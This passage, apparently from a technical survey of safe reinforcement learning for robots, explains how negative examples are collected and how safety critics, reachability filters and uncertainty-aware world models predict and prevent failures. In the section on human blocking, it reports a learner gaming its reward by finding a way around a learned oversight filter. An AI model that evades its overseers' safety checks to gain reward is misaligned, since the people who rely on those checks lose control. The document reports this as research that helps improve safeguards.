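For longer sequences of actions, the algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. It flags a combination if it causes damage or leads to a state where every available action is already flagged. The flags spread backwards from the damage to earlier states where it can no longer be avoided, much as in Ameloot's algorithm.

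The flags do not depend on the reward, so the robot can keep them when it gets a new task. Each entry is either 0 or minus infinity, and the algorithm adds it to the ordinary value estimate, so no reward can outweigh a flag. Learning the flags also takes fewer samples than learning the best policy, because one damage event is enough to rule out an action, while comparing two good actions requires accurate averages.

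In a simulated test, a robot learned the flags for a square room with an obstacle in the middle, then learned to reach a goal. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary learner with 20,000 practice runs reached it in 49. But learning the flags took two million runs, many of which could end with the robot hitting something.

The result limits damage but does not prevent it. The cart above still has three collisions, one for each unsafe route. If its designers tolerate a small risk on each route, the cart needs several collisions to tell an unacceptable route from an acceptable one. Castellano and colleagues say that unsafe events are unavoidable for a learner with no model of its surroundings. Their proof also assumes a finite number of states and a learner that can try any action from any state on demand, which for the cart would include driving at a person.

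### Training with no unsafe action at all

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proves that a robot can learn without taking any unsafe actions if it starts with a policy known to be safe and a set of candidate safety rules that includes the true one, and if an expert can label actions as safe or unsafe between attempts.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs. Suppose its safe policy is to stay still, and each candidate rule forbids driving forward within a certain distance of the top step, between 5 and 50 cm. Their algorithm, SABRE, would work roughly as follows.

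1. Beyond 50 cm, every candidate rule allows the robot to drive forward, so it drives up to the 50 cm mark and stops.
2. After the run, the owner looks at the robot's camera image and says whether driving forward from there would have been safe. If so, the robot discards the 50 cm rule.
3. In the next run it advances another 5 cm, and the owner answers again.
4. At 15 cm the owner says no. The robot has learned where the danger begins from eight answers, without ever driving forward from that point.

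SABRE seeks out states where the remaining rules disagree, because labels are most informative there. It starts on the real task only when few such states are left. In a small simulated problem with five-step attempts, it took no unsafe actions in 7,000 attempts and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard algorithm reached a similar score but took many unsafe actions.

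All of this depends on the starting knowledge. If the floor is sometimes wet and the candidate rules cover only distance, they can all classify an action as safe when it isn't. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence a major limitation. A safe policy may also be hard to find. Staying still works for a vacuum cleaner, but a humanoid that freezes mid-stride falls over, and a moving cart needs room to stop. The expert also has to recognise the danger from what the robot recorded.

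Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, reach a similar conclusion for a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. The learner's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, the same calculation that turned a 0.1% risk per trial into near-certain disaster over 5,000 trials. They prove that, in general, the learner must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, it can ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this second result to learners whose mistakes can permanently change their situation, provided that they can transfer knowledge between similar states.

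Castellano's learner finds out what is dangerous by incurring damage. The other methods rely on an expert or mentor, and on an assumption about how one situation relates to another. In practice, a team has to work out which source of knowledge is feasible and which dangers that source will miss.

### Staged failures and near misses

The most direct way to get negative examples is to cause mild failures on purpose, under supervision, much as Li and colleagues did to train their safety critic. A team working on the delivery cart could push it slowly into a foam dummy and label the last second before contact.

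Staging takes time because someone has to set up, record and clean up after each failure. It also covers only the failures someone thought of, and the stand-ins may not behave like the real thing. A cart trained with a foam dummy that never steps sideways could fail around people who do, just as Nakamura's safety filter failed with stiffer bags of sweets. Simulation can supply more varied failures, but it also has trouble reproducing contact realistically.

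Near misses occur without anyone arranging them. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) notes that they are much more frequent than crashes and so provide richer data. Suppose the cart has 1,000 near misses for every collision. At the limit calculated earlier of two disasters per million trips, it would have about ten near misses in 5,000 trips and a 1% chance of a collision.

A robot with an emergency brake can record near misses automatically. *SAFER* (2022) trains a mobile robot in the real world using its automatic brake's activations as the learning signal, so the robot doesn't have to hit anything. This works only for dangers the brake can detect. If its sensor can't detect a glass door or a hand reaching down from above, the training data won't include brake activations for either.

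Without such a trigger, someone has to decide what counts as a near miss. *Quantitative Risk Indices for Autonomous Vehicle Training Systems* (2021) calls the definition arbitrary, since it usually means a "sudden" manoeuvre that people label by hand. A smooth approach that stops just short of someone's foot might not count, while hard braking for a plastic bag would. Near misses are also rare in absolute terms. According to *Edge Computing for Real-Time Near-Crash Detection for Smart Transportation Applications* (2020), finding them in road recordings takes a lot of computing power, bandwidth and storage. Some disasters give no warning that a camera could record, as when a gripper suddenly loses power while holding something heavy over a person.

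### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A human overseer can supply examples of disaster by stopping the robot just before one happens. Saunders and colleagues tested this in the same 2017 study that used Pong to investigate forgetting. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching every frame of a slowed-down Atari game along with the action the learner was about to take. If they judged the action catastrophic, they blocked it and the game received a safe one instead. In Pong, the safe action was always to move the paddle up. The learner also received a penalty for attempting the blocked action.

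The software recorded each frame, the proposed action and whether the overseer had blocked it. After about four and a half hours, the team paused the game and trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions. It scored how likely each action was to be catastrophic and blocked every action whose score was above a threshold. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, the team suggests starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the learner can make progress.

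The Blocker, a safety filter trained on human judgements, then replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. It stayed on permanently, so the learner could forget what it had learned about danger without causing a catastrophe.

The team defined one kind of catastrophe for each game. Without any oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 of them per game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
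|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

The Pong Blocker also worked with learners it had not seen in training. It stopped every catastrophe, even with a learner previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. One set of human labels could therefore protect several robots, at least when the danger is as simple as crossing a line on a screen.

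Road Runner was harder because the learner could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by struggling through the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to prevent this because its training data contained too few similar examples. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight.

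The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels for the 20,000 frames. The retrained Blocker cut deaths by a factor of 20, to the rate in the table, so a few wrong labels can make a large difference. The learner still died about once every 10,000 frames, and a reward-seeking learner will keep finding whatever the Blocker misses.

All three catastrophes were also easy to prevent at the last moment, so the overseers didn't need to be good at the games. They only had to recognize a catastrophe one move ahead. That is too late in a doomed state, where no action can prevent the catastrophe.

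### How the human hours add up

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the overseer took an average of 0.8 seconds per observation. The learner attempted a catastrophic action about once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

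The middle number grows as the learner improves. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophic action only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that safe from the start, a person would have had to watch continuously for about 110 days, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts, to collect 120 examples. Negative examples therefore take longer to collect from a safer robot. The team also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can fall from ledges in many rooms. A learner might need 100 million frames to reach them all, and a person would need at least a year to oversee that many.

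Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to save the overseer time. The learner could look for catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. It could also call the overseer only when it approaches danger or enters unfamiliar territory, but then the software that decides when to call must never miss a new danger. They conclude that their version would not scale to more complex environments.

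Physical robots also make timing a problem. *MILE* (2025) points out that conveying a robot's action without taking it is difficult and slow, so people usually have to intervene before they have seen what the robot will do. They rely on what they expect it to do and what is at stake, and will step in sooner if it is moving quickly towards a glass jar. A moving robot can't always wait for the overseer as the game could. If a person takes 0.8 seconds to react, as in Pong, a cart at 2 m/s travels 1.6 m in that time, more than twice the 0.7 m it needs to stop. Remote control adds further delay. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) lists this delay and noisy sensor readings among the reasons few teams had tried this kind of training on real robots.

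### What an intervention means

People also intervene for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks and tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action only an estimated 52% to 70% of the time.

A classifier trained on every intervention may learn to recognise a stuck robot instead of a dangerous one. Even an explicit stop signal can be ambiguous. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), the operator can declare an immediate failure and force a reset, which provides a negative label before any harm occurs. But the operator uses the same signal for dangerous states and for deadlocks that can't be corrected. A second button would be an easy way to separate the two.

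Automating interventions can make the imbalance worse. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect when a robot arm had stopped making progress and to guide it back. Across five real tasks, it cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. This saves labour, but the model was designed to detect stalled progress, not danger. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps the human override as a separate safety layer. A team using such a system still needs someone to watch for danger, and that person may have long periods with nothing to do.

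### Sharing one robot's mistakes

If a disaster does happen, other robots can at least avoid repeating it. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) record every catastrophic combination of state and action in a table and prevent their learners from taking that action in that state again. Their method, ShieldPPO, extends PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

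They tested ShieldPPO in a grid world where lava occasionally covered some tiles. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping in lava. Ordinary PPO and a method designed to avoid risk both mostly learned to stand still. ShieldPPO learned the best route and never repeated a mistake. When ten learners shared a table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than with individual tables and made fewer mistakes as a group.

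A shared table could greatly reduce the number of mistakes a fleet makes. If there are 50 distinct mistakes to make, ten robots with separate tables could make up to 500 in total, while a shared table would limit them to about 50. However, each mistake still has to happen once, which is unacceptable if the mistake is crushing someone's hand.

Shperberg and colleagues also make three strong assumptions. The first is that the world consists of a limited number of distinct states. A real robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its current state would hardly ever match an entry in an exact table. A neural network could generalise from the stored mistakes, but it might also allow the robot to repeat one. The table must also fit in memory, which is a smaller problem.

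The third assumption is that the learner finds out which action was the mistake. If the cart hits someone after braking too late, the table should include the earlier decision to keep going. Shperberg and colleagues suggest replaying the accident backwards in a simulator or having experts investigate it, as they do for aviation accidents. An investigation could also produce a general rule, such as "slow down before blind corners", which would be far more useful to another robot than a record of one exact position and speed.

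### Learning from disasters that never happened

A robot can learn from invented disasters if a human reviewer can look at any record of what it sensed and did, real or invented, and say whether it shows a catastrophe. Before each real attempt, a second program, called the adversary, invents situations, and the robot's policy chooses actions in them. When the reviewer finds a catastrophe in the resulting record, the policy receives a reward of −1 and the adversary receives +1. The robot makes its real attempt only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row to produce a catastrophe.

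Searching every possible situation would in principle find every mistake, but the number of situations grows exponentially with their length. An adversary can search only some of them, and if it is bad at finding disasters, its failure to find one is weak evidence that the robot is safe. The situations must also be ones the robot could reasonably be expected to handle. Otherwise the adversary can always cause a disaster by placing a person directly in front of a moving cart. The reviewer has the same difficulty as Bennett's expert and will mislabel a catastrophe that looks harmless in the record.

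A related method, ReQueST, has worked in a simulated 3D world. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people spend 160 hours exploring an arena while trying not to fall off its edge. The team used the recordings to train a world model, which then generated short videos of behaviour. Reviewers spent another 10 hours drawing curves to rate each moment of the videos, with negative values near the edge, and the team used these ratings to train a reward model. Some videos showed behaviour that the reward model rated especially high or low, to expose its errors. The learner then used both models to plan its movements and collect apples.

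Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training an ordinary learner, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the unsafe events in ReQueST's training were mistakes by the people exploring the arena. When the team removed those recordings and repeated the training, the learner's safety did not change significantly. It had learned to avoid falling without any recorded falls, because the reviewers had marked the approach to the edge as bad. ReQueST's learner collected about two of the three apples, while the ordinary learner collected all three.

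This is good evidence that people can supply negative examples without anyone causing a disaster, though the study involved no physical robot. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), which introduced the original method, says the method's main practical limitation is that it needs a learned model of the environment. Rahtz and colleagues add that some disasters give no visible warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor looks safe until the gripper opens. They suggest training on plastic cups, which again relies on the stand-in behaving like the real object.

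### Choosing a source

The table compares the sources by what they cost and what they are likely to miss.

| Source | Main cost | Likely blind spots | Does harm have to happen first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged failures | Time to set up, record and reset each one | Failures nobody thought of, and stand-ins that behave differently | Only in a mild form |
| Near misses | Long periods of operation, plus storage and labelling | Dangers that give no warning or that the sensors can't detect | No |
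| A person who blocks actions | Constant attention, from hours to many months | Fast events, and dangers that look unlike the labelled ones | No, if the person is always in time |
| Shared mistakes | At least one accident of each kind, and an investigation | Anything that has not happened yet | Yes |
| Imagined disasters | 170 hours of human work in Rahtz's test, plus a good world model | Anything the model can't predict or the reviewer can't recognise | No |

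For injuries and other irreversible harm, shared mistakes should be a last resort, although failing to record an accident that has already happened would be irresponsible. The other four sources complement each other. A team training the delivery cart could start with staged collisions at walking pace, which let it control what the data contains. It could then log every emergency stop during supervised driving and ask reviewers to judge imagined variations on the closest calls, such as the same corner with a child coming round it. Having a person block dangerous actions makes most sense early in training, when the cart drives slowly and still attempts enough of them to justify the overseer's time.

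## Training the robot to predict disaster

Most negative examples mark only the moment when something goes wrong. If a team records its delivery cart rolling into a foam dummy, the violation signal is 1 at the step of contact and 0 at every earlier step. The cart needs a warning while it can still stop, so training has to propagate the label from the collision back to the steps that led to it.

### How one label becomes an early warning

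A safety critic carries the label back much as a value function spreads a reward, by comparing each estimate with the next one. Nakamura and colleagues used a common form of the rule:

risk now = violation signal + (1 − violation signal) × discount × risk at the next step.

If a violation happens at this step, the risk is 1. Otherwise it is the next step's risk, shrunk by the discount.

Suppose the cart drives straight at the dummy at 2 m/s and the critic makes an estimate every 0.1 seconds. The risk is 1 at the collision, and each step further back multiplies it by the discount once more, so

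risk *k* steps before the collision = discountᵏ.

| Steps before the collision | Distance to the dummy | Risk with discount 0.9 | Risk with discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 m | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.0 m | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 2.2 m | 0.31 | 0.0005 |
| 12 | 2.4 m | 0.28 | 0.0002 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.3, a critic trained with a discount of 0.9 gives a warning 11 steps ahead. A critic trained on the same label with a discount of 0.5 gives a warning only one step ahead, when the cart is 0.2 m from the dummy. That is too late, because the cart takes five steps to brake and travels 0.7 m, including its reaction delay. To get five steps of warning at this threshold, the discount must be at least 0.79.

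The warning spreads slowly to earlier steps. Suppose training goes through the recording repeatedly and updates every step from the previous round's estimates. The first round sets the estimated risk at the collision to 1, the second sets the step before it to 0.9, and the step 11 before the collision gets its estimate only in the twelfth. A neural network needs many more rounds because it moves only part of the way in each update, but it can also raise the estimated risk for similar approaches that nobody recorded.

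The resulting number combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would come, so it isn't a plain probability. A certain collision 11 steps away scores 0.31, and so does a 31% chance of an immediate one. A 1% chance of hitting someone at the next step scores 0.009, which would never set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.3. Protecting people therefore requires a much lower threshold, but this can make the alarm come too early. At 0.01, the critic with a discount of 0.9 would raise the alarm 43 steps before a certain collision, when the cart is still 8.6 m away.

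### Whether the robot can still avoid it

The critic's estimate assumes that the current policy stays in control. The cart in the table never brakes, so its risk at 1.4 m is 0.48. A cart whose policy always brakes 1 m from an obstacle has a risk of 0 at the same distance and speed. Both estimates are correct for their own policies, but they go out of date whenever training changes the policy. Early in training, when the policy is clumsy, the critic also marks as dangerous states that a better policy could handle easily.

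Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory behind the safety value, instead assumes the best possible action at every step. At 1.4 m, both carts have a safety value of +0.7 m, because either could stop with 0.7 m to spare. The value is negative only when no action can prevent failure. It depends on the brakes and the floor, not the policy, so one filter can be used with many policies.

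A filter based on the safety value also leaves the robot more freedom. The critic stops a cart that isn't braking at 2.2 m, while the filter lets it continue until about 0.7 m. But there the cart has to brake immediately and as hard as it can, so a small error in the estimate means a collision. Engineers usually set the alarm threshold a little above zero to allow for such errors and for delays in the system.

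The safety value is difficult to learn in its original form, because wrong answers can satisfy the rule. Suppose the cart is parked and its margin is +1 m forever. Its safety value should equal the smaller of +1 and the next safety value. The right answer is +1, but −5 fits equally well, since the smaller of +1 and −5 is −5. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted version:

safety value = (1 − discount) × margin now + discount × the smaller of (margin now) and (safety value after the best action).

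With a discount of 0.9, a wrong estimate of −5 becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4 after one update, and further updates bring it up to +1.

The discount again determines whether the warning comes in time. Take the doomed cart that is moving at 2 m/s, 0.4 m from a person. If it brakes as hard as possible, its margin at intervals of 0.1 seconds will be

0.40, 0.20, 0.02, −0.12, −0.22, −0.28 and −0.30 m.

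Working backwards from the last value with a discount of 0.9 gives the starting state a safety value of −0.14 m. This is weaker than the true −0.30 m, but still marks the state as unsafe. A discount of 0.5 gives +0.23 m, which marks the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) raises the discount from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training in its robot-arm tasks, which brings the learned value close to the undiscounted one by the end.

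Engineers can calculate the safety value exactly only for simple machines. The traditional method divides the range of each variable into steps to form a grid. A car described by its position and heading has three variables, so 100 divisions of each give a million cells. A seven-joint arm has seven angles and seven speeds, so the same divisions would give 10²⁸ cells, and the objects it handles would add more. For an arm, a network has to learn an approximation, and the exact method's guarantee no longer applies.

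The two kinds of estimate are not always this different. For their comparison, Nakamura's team trained the risk critic on a policy that always chose the action with the lowest estimated risk, so it also assumed that the robot would do its best to stay safe. The safety value still gave better results in the block-lifting test, so its advantage there did not come only from assuming better actions.

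### Overestimating the risk on purpose

A new critic has been trained on few violations, so its risk estimates are poor, and a robot that picks the action with the lowest estimate makes the errors worse. Suppose the policy proposes 100 actions that each carry a 5% risk, and the critic's estimates are off by up to four percentage points either way. The lowest estimate will be close to 1%, so the robot will pick an action that is about five times as risky as estimated. Such underestimates matter more than false alarms, which only slow the robot down, because the robot goes ahead with the action.

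Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore train their critic to overestimate risk. In addition to the ordinary update, training raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the estimated risk of actions in the recorded data. These changes cancel out for an action that appears equally often in both. An action that the policy would choose but the robot has never tried gets only the increase, so the critic rates it as riskier until the robot's experience corrects the estimate.

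At each step, the policy proposes an action and the critic checks it against a threshold. If the risk is too high, the policy proposes another, up to 100 times. If none passes, the robot takes the least risky action it has found, which may still be dangerous. The threshold depends on how much of the failure budget remains:

threshold = (1 − discount) × (budget − failure rate in the previous round).

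When recent failures exceed the budget, the threshold becomes negative and no action with a positive estimated risk can pass.

The main theorem limits the chance that an updated policy fails in an attempt. With high probability,

chance of failure ≤ budget + sampling error − overestimate ÷ (1 − discount) + policy-change term.

The sampling error shrinks as the robot makes more attempts, and a larger overestimate lowers the limit. The last term covers the fact that the robot measured its failure rate under the old policy, and the new one will lead it into different states:

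policy-change term = √(2 × allowed policy change) × discount × largest average change in risk ÷ (1 − discount)².

If the allowed policy change and the largest average change in risk are both 0.01, the term is about 0.13 with a discount of 0.9 and about 14 with a discount of 0.99. The first value is informative, though not reassuring. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the second makes the limit meaningless unless the overestimate is large enough to offset it. A discount closer to 1 therefore gives earlier warnings but a much weaker guarantee.

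The proof also assumes that each update solves the constrained learning problem exactly, but a neural network solves it only approximately. The team say that the proof cannot precisely account for the critic's errors early in training.

A further theorem shows that if the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. For example, a limit of 10 failures after 10,000 steps would rise to 100 after a million. That could be acceptable for a small robot that falls over, but not for one that might injure someone.

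In the simulated experiments, the usual limit was a 3% failure rate, or 150 failures in 5,000 attempts. The team compared their method with ordinary learning, a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, an earlier constrained method and a critic that used disagreement between several networks. Their method had fewer failures and similar or better task scores. The earlier constrained method and the several-network critic also eventually got close to zero failures, but took longer. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning.

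The four-legged robot started with a controller that could already stand, because walking was too difficult to learn from scratch. Bharadhwaj and colleagues expect that, without further assumptions, their approach will fail on tasks where the robot struggles to stay stable. Choosing the least risky action doesn't help much if almost every action leads to a fall.

### Predicting a spill from camera images

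So far the safety value has relied on a measurable margin, such as the distance to a person. But no sensor measures how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. Nakamura and colleagues developed a *latent safety filter*, which learns both the margin and the physics from images. "Latent" refers to the compressed description of the scene that the filter uses for its calculations.

1. **Encoder.** A network compresses the camera images and the arm's position readings into a list of numbers, the latent state. In the simpler simulated tests, the list had 544 entries.
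2. **World model.** A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. It trains on recordings of the robot and needs no safety labels.
3. **Failure classifier.** People or software label recorded images as safe or failed. A small network learns to give safe latent states a positive score and failed ones a negative score, and this score serves as the margin.
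4. **Imagined reachability.** Training picks a recorded image, encodes it and lets the world model predict what would happen under different actions. It applies the discounted safety update to these imagined futures, and learns a safety value together with a policy that keeps that value as high as possible. The robot itself does not move.

Once the robot is working, the filter checks each proposed action by predicting the latent state that would follow. If that state's safety value is above the alarm level, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over for that step. On the real arm, the filter ran this check 15 times a second.

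The imagined futures are short because prediction errors build up. For a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, they lasted 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds. The car is simple enough for an exact solution, so the team could measure how much learning from images reduced accuracy. The image-based filter misjudged 2.4% of states, while a learned filter with access to the car's true position misjudged 1.9%. The team then started the car in 250 states from which it could certainly stay safe. The image-based safety policy avoided a collision in 240 of them, and the policy with the true position did so in 246. Learning from images did little harm here, but the image-based policy still crashed from 4% of the starting states, even in this simple problem.

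The block-lifting task was harder. Without a filter, the robot knocked over a red block in 36% of runs, although its training had included a penalty for doing so. With the filter, it knocked one over in only eight fewer runs out of 50, so chance may account for part of the improvement.

The evidence from the real arm is stronger. The team trained a deliberately bad policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted a bag of Skittles by its closed end. They had sealed the opening from the inside, so nothing fell out and the policy never learned that the movement was dangerous. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter cut this to 4 of 15, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. A well-trained policy, which gripped the bag in the middle, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

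The same filter worked when a person controlled the arm remotely. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed a side-to-side swing enough to keep the sweets in, and did nothing when the operator lifted the bag by its open end. A force or speed limit could not easily separate these cases, because the danger of a movement depends on where the gripper holds the bag.

Training the filter still requires negative examples. Of its 1,300 training recordings, 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed safe grasps and 150 showed the bag spilling. Spilling sweets does almost no damage, so the team could record as many spills as it liked. Adding another rule, such as keeping the bag away from a hot surface, would also require recalculating the safety value.

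### When the model imagines safety

Gaps in a world model's data can make a filter too cautious, as with the car whose training data included no right turns, but they can also make it too confident. Seo and colleagues trained a world model of a car that had to avoid two regions, but the recordings never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A model of this kind tends to produce scenes like those in its training data.

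Imagined reachability makes such an error more dangerous because it selects the action with the best predicted outcome. If the model correctly predicts that 19 evasive actions will fail but wrongly predicts that a twentieth will carry the car to safety, the safety policy will learn to choose the twentieth. The value of every state leading to that point will rise too. The robot may then fail to avoid even the dangers that its training data did cover.

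Looking for strange predictions doesn't solve the problem, because the predicted scene looks normal. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, using 1,000 recordings that never entered the forbidden region. A detector that judged only the latent state's familiarity recognised 56% of the unsafe states, while one that also considered the action recognised 87%.

Their own method, UNISafe, recognised 95%. It trains several small networks (ten for the car and five for the robot arm), each starting from different random weights, to predict the next latent state. Training makes their predictions similar where there is plenty of data, but the predictions tend to differ where there is none.

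Some disagreement between outcomes is just chance, which more data would not remove. Each network therefore predicts a spread of outcomes, and UNISafe measures

uncertainty from missing data = spread of all the predictions pooled together − average spread of the individual predictions.

Suppose a wobbling block could fall left or right with equal probability. If every network predicts exactly that, the pooled spread is no wider than each individual one, and the uncertainty is zero. If some networks confidently predict left and others right, the pooled spread is much wider, which suggests that the model hasn't seen enough of this situation. (The formula measures spread with a form of entropy.)

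UNISafe then needs a threshold for how uncertain a prediction must be to count as unfamiliar. For a real robot playing Jenga, the game of pulling blocks out of a tower, the team set aside 30 recordings. They found the uncertainty level that 90% of each recording's steps stayed below, and took the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold. This procedure, called conformal prediction, gives at least a 90% chance that a new recording of the same kind will have at least 90% of its steps below the threshold. It limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch an unfamiliar danger.

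The threshold makes a large difference. When the team raised it by 0.3 in the car test, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, it recognised 96%, but the share of safe states it accepted fell from 93% to 85%.

The last change is to the margin:

new margin = the smaller of (failure classifier's score) and (a constant × (threshold − uncertainty)).

An unfamiliar prediction now gives a negative margin, just like a spill or a fallen block. The robot can therefore use the reachability calculation to avoid unfamiliar states early, along with any states that would inevitably lead to them.

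A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. The team tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Did not finish | Succeeded safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Deliberately pessimistic values, with no uncertainty estimate | 33% | 4% | 63% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Uncertainty filter trained on successes only | 28% | 1% | 71% |
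| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| UNISafe with chance counted as uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 54% |

The pessimistic method adapts the general technique that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used. It did worse than the plain latent safety filter, but it also lacked a world model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. Counting chance as uncertainty led to the fewest failures, but the robot left more than a quarter of its tasks unfinished. UNISafe had a milder form of this drawback, stepping in about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the latent safety filter.

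The filter trained on successes had no examples of falling blocks and treated anything unfamiliar as dangerous. It cut failures from 41% to 28%, roughly as much as a filter that learned from labelled failures without an uncertainty estimate. Combining labelled failures with an uncertainty estimate cut them to 20%. A robot can learn some caution from good behaviour alone, but labelled failures still helped a lot in this task. In the simple car test, recordings of safe driving were nearly enough on their own.

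For the real Jenga tower, the team trained UNISafe on recordings of 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that touched nothing. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the latent safety filter. When a person controlled the arm, UNISafe allowed the careful tilting that the game requires and corrected erratic movements.

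If even the safety policy's action is too uncertain, UNISafe stops the robot so that a person can help. Changing a block's colour did not trigger a stop as long as the predictions stayed reliable, but a drastic change in the scene did. Stopping is reasonable for an arm beside a wooden tower, but a moving cart or a walking humanoid needs a safe way to stop.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the networks can agree and still be wrong, even in familiar situations. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it, and they give no guarantee for the filter as a whole.

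### Practising in imagined video

The latent safety filters correct a policy's actions without changing the policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model to retrain the policy, which is a vision-language-action model. All of its unsafe training data comes from simulation. The team adapted a general video generator to predict what a robot's camera will see after each set of eight small movements. For each group of four tasks, they used 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which included a collision.

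Two more networks score the imagined attempts. One takes the predicted images and estimates whether the robot is completing the task. The other takes the current latent state and the next eight movements, and estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step. On recordings not used in training, this second network gave a step with contact a higher chance than a safe step between 91% and 97% of the time.

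The policy imagines 16 attempts at the same task from the same starting image. Training compares each one with the group average:

training signal = relative task score − multiplier × relative collision risk.

The risk of an attempt is the average risk of its 16 most dangerous steps, so a long safe stretch doesn't dilute a brief collision. The multiplier on risk starts at 0.2 and adjusts to a risk budget, as in other constrained methods. Suppose an attempt scores one standard deviation above average for the task but two above average for risk. With the starting multiplier, its training signal is 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.6, so the policy learns to act that way more often. The signal would discourage the attempt only if the multiplier were above 0.5.

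In simulated tests with an obstacle near the target object, the retrained policy completed 53% of tasks without a collision. The best competing method, which also learned under a safety constraint but without a world model, completed 45%. Most of the gain seems to have come from completing more tasks, because the two methods avoided collisions at similar rates, in 73% and 71% of runs averaged over the 16 tasks. When the obstacle stood farther away, in the robot's path, an arrangement neither method had trained on, they completed almost the same share of tasks without a collision, 49.6% and 49.5%.

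The difference was much larger on real Franka arms. The team adapted the policy with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and collected no unsafe data on the hardware. The policy succeeded safely in 70% of trials over five tasks with ten trials each, compared with 36% for the next best method. It completed 38 of the 50 trials and touched the obstacle in three. Another policy trained in a world model, but without a safety signal, completed 33 and touched the obstacle in 22. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be luck, so learning from simulated collisions helped the robot avoid real ones.

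However, the obstacle was a box in plain view, and a light brush counted the same as a hard blow. *SafeDojo* lists the lack of force information and the build-up of errors in long predictions among its limitations. A robot that meets the risk budget in imagined video may still exceed it in reality. The retrained policy has no built-in check on its actions during use, so its developers recommend pairing it with runtime monitoring and human oversight.

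## Stepping in before the disaster while the robot learns

A risk estimate can prevent a disaster only if another part of the system acts on it. Intervening is harder during training than afterwards, because a learning robot keeps changing its policy and deliberately tries actions whose results it can't predict. Each intervention also ends up in the training data, so a poorly designed one can teach the robot the wrong thing.

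### A second policy that takes over

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that later methods build on. Its example is a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot knocks the carton over, it learns nothing more until someone mops up the milk and puts the carton back. A single policy rewarded for fetching the milk and penalized for spilling it has to trade one aim against the other, so *Recovery RL* uses two policies. The task policy learns only from the task reward, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the risk that a safety critic estimates.

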